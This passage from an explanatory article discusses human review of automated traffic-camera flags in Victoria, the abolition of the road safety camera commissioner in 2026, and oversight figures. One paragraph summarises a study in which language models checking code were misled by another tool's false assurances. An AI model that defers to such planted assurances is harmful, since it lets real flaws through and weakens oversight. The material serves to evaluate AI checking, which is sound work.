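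Errors of interpretation are different, because removing the reviewer would mostly hide them. A government that dropped human review would set the software to flag far fewer drivers, since fining everyone flagged in Victoria would have meant about 4.6 million fines instead of 188,493. Some of the remaining flags would still be wrong, but reviewers' rejections are the main record of the software's mistakes, and without them an agency would learn of errors mostly from drivers who complained. A fall in recorded errors could then look like an improvement.

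A second AI system could do some of the checking. The closest evidence comes from computer security. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested how well large language models found flaws in program code when given notes from another tool, some of which were false. The models disputed false alarms far more often than false assurances that the code was safe, and the false assurances cut their detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. Checking each note in a separate step raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the assurances were false, but the gain for a second model was smaller and could have been due to chance.

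A traffic flag is a kind of alarm, so this is mildly encouraging for an AI that checks flags, but less so for one that relies on another system's assurance, such as a record that a speed sign and its camera showed the same limit.

An agency could fairly compare its reviewers with the software that might replace them by giving both the same new hidden test images. If the software approved fewer flags against innocent drivers and just as many against offenders, the case for having people review the photographs would be much weaker.

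### Victoria abolishes its commissioner

Taylor's term ended in October 2025. In March 2026, the Victorian Parliament abolished his office by repealing the law that had created it in 2011. According to the Department of Justice and Community Safety's *Road safety camera system oversight*, the government no longer considered a separate body necessary because the camera system had matured.

The department now handles complaints, commissions public opinion surveys and arranges "independent performance reviews" of the cameras' accuracy and reliability. It also manages the cameras, so drivers must complain about the system to the organisation that runs it. Courts can still hear individual cases, and the state's Auditor-General can still investigate, but neither monitors the system continuously as the commissioner did.

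The office had three full-time staff and could not cancel fines, but it did track whether the commissioners' recommendations were carried out. In mid-2025 the department was still working on 21 of the 123. One of Taylor's last recommendations was that the department and the police look into giving drivers wider access to red-light camera video. The video usually covers about 12 seconds, and the police rarely request it.

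The commissioner's oversight was strongest on equipment. In 2024–25 the department certified 665 speed-measuring units in fixed cameras, and fewer than 2% of independent site tests found a system that did not comply with the rules. Taylor's report gives no comparable figure for the people who decide whether a photograph shows a phone.
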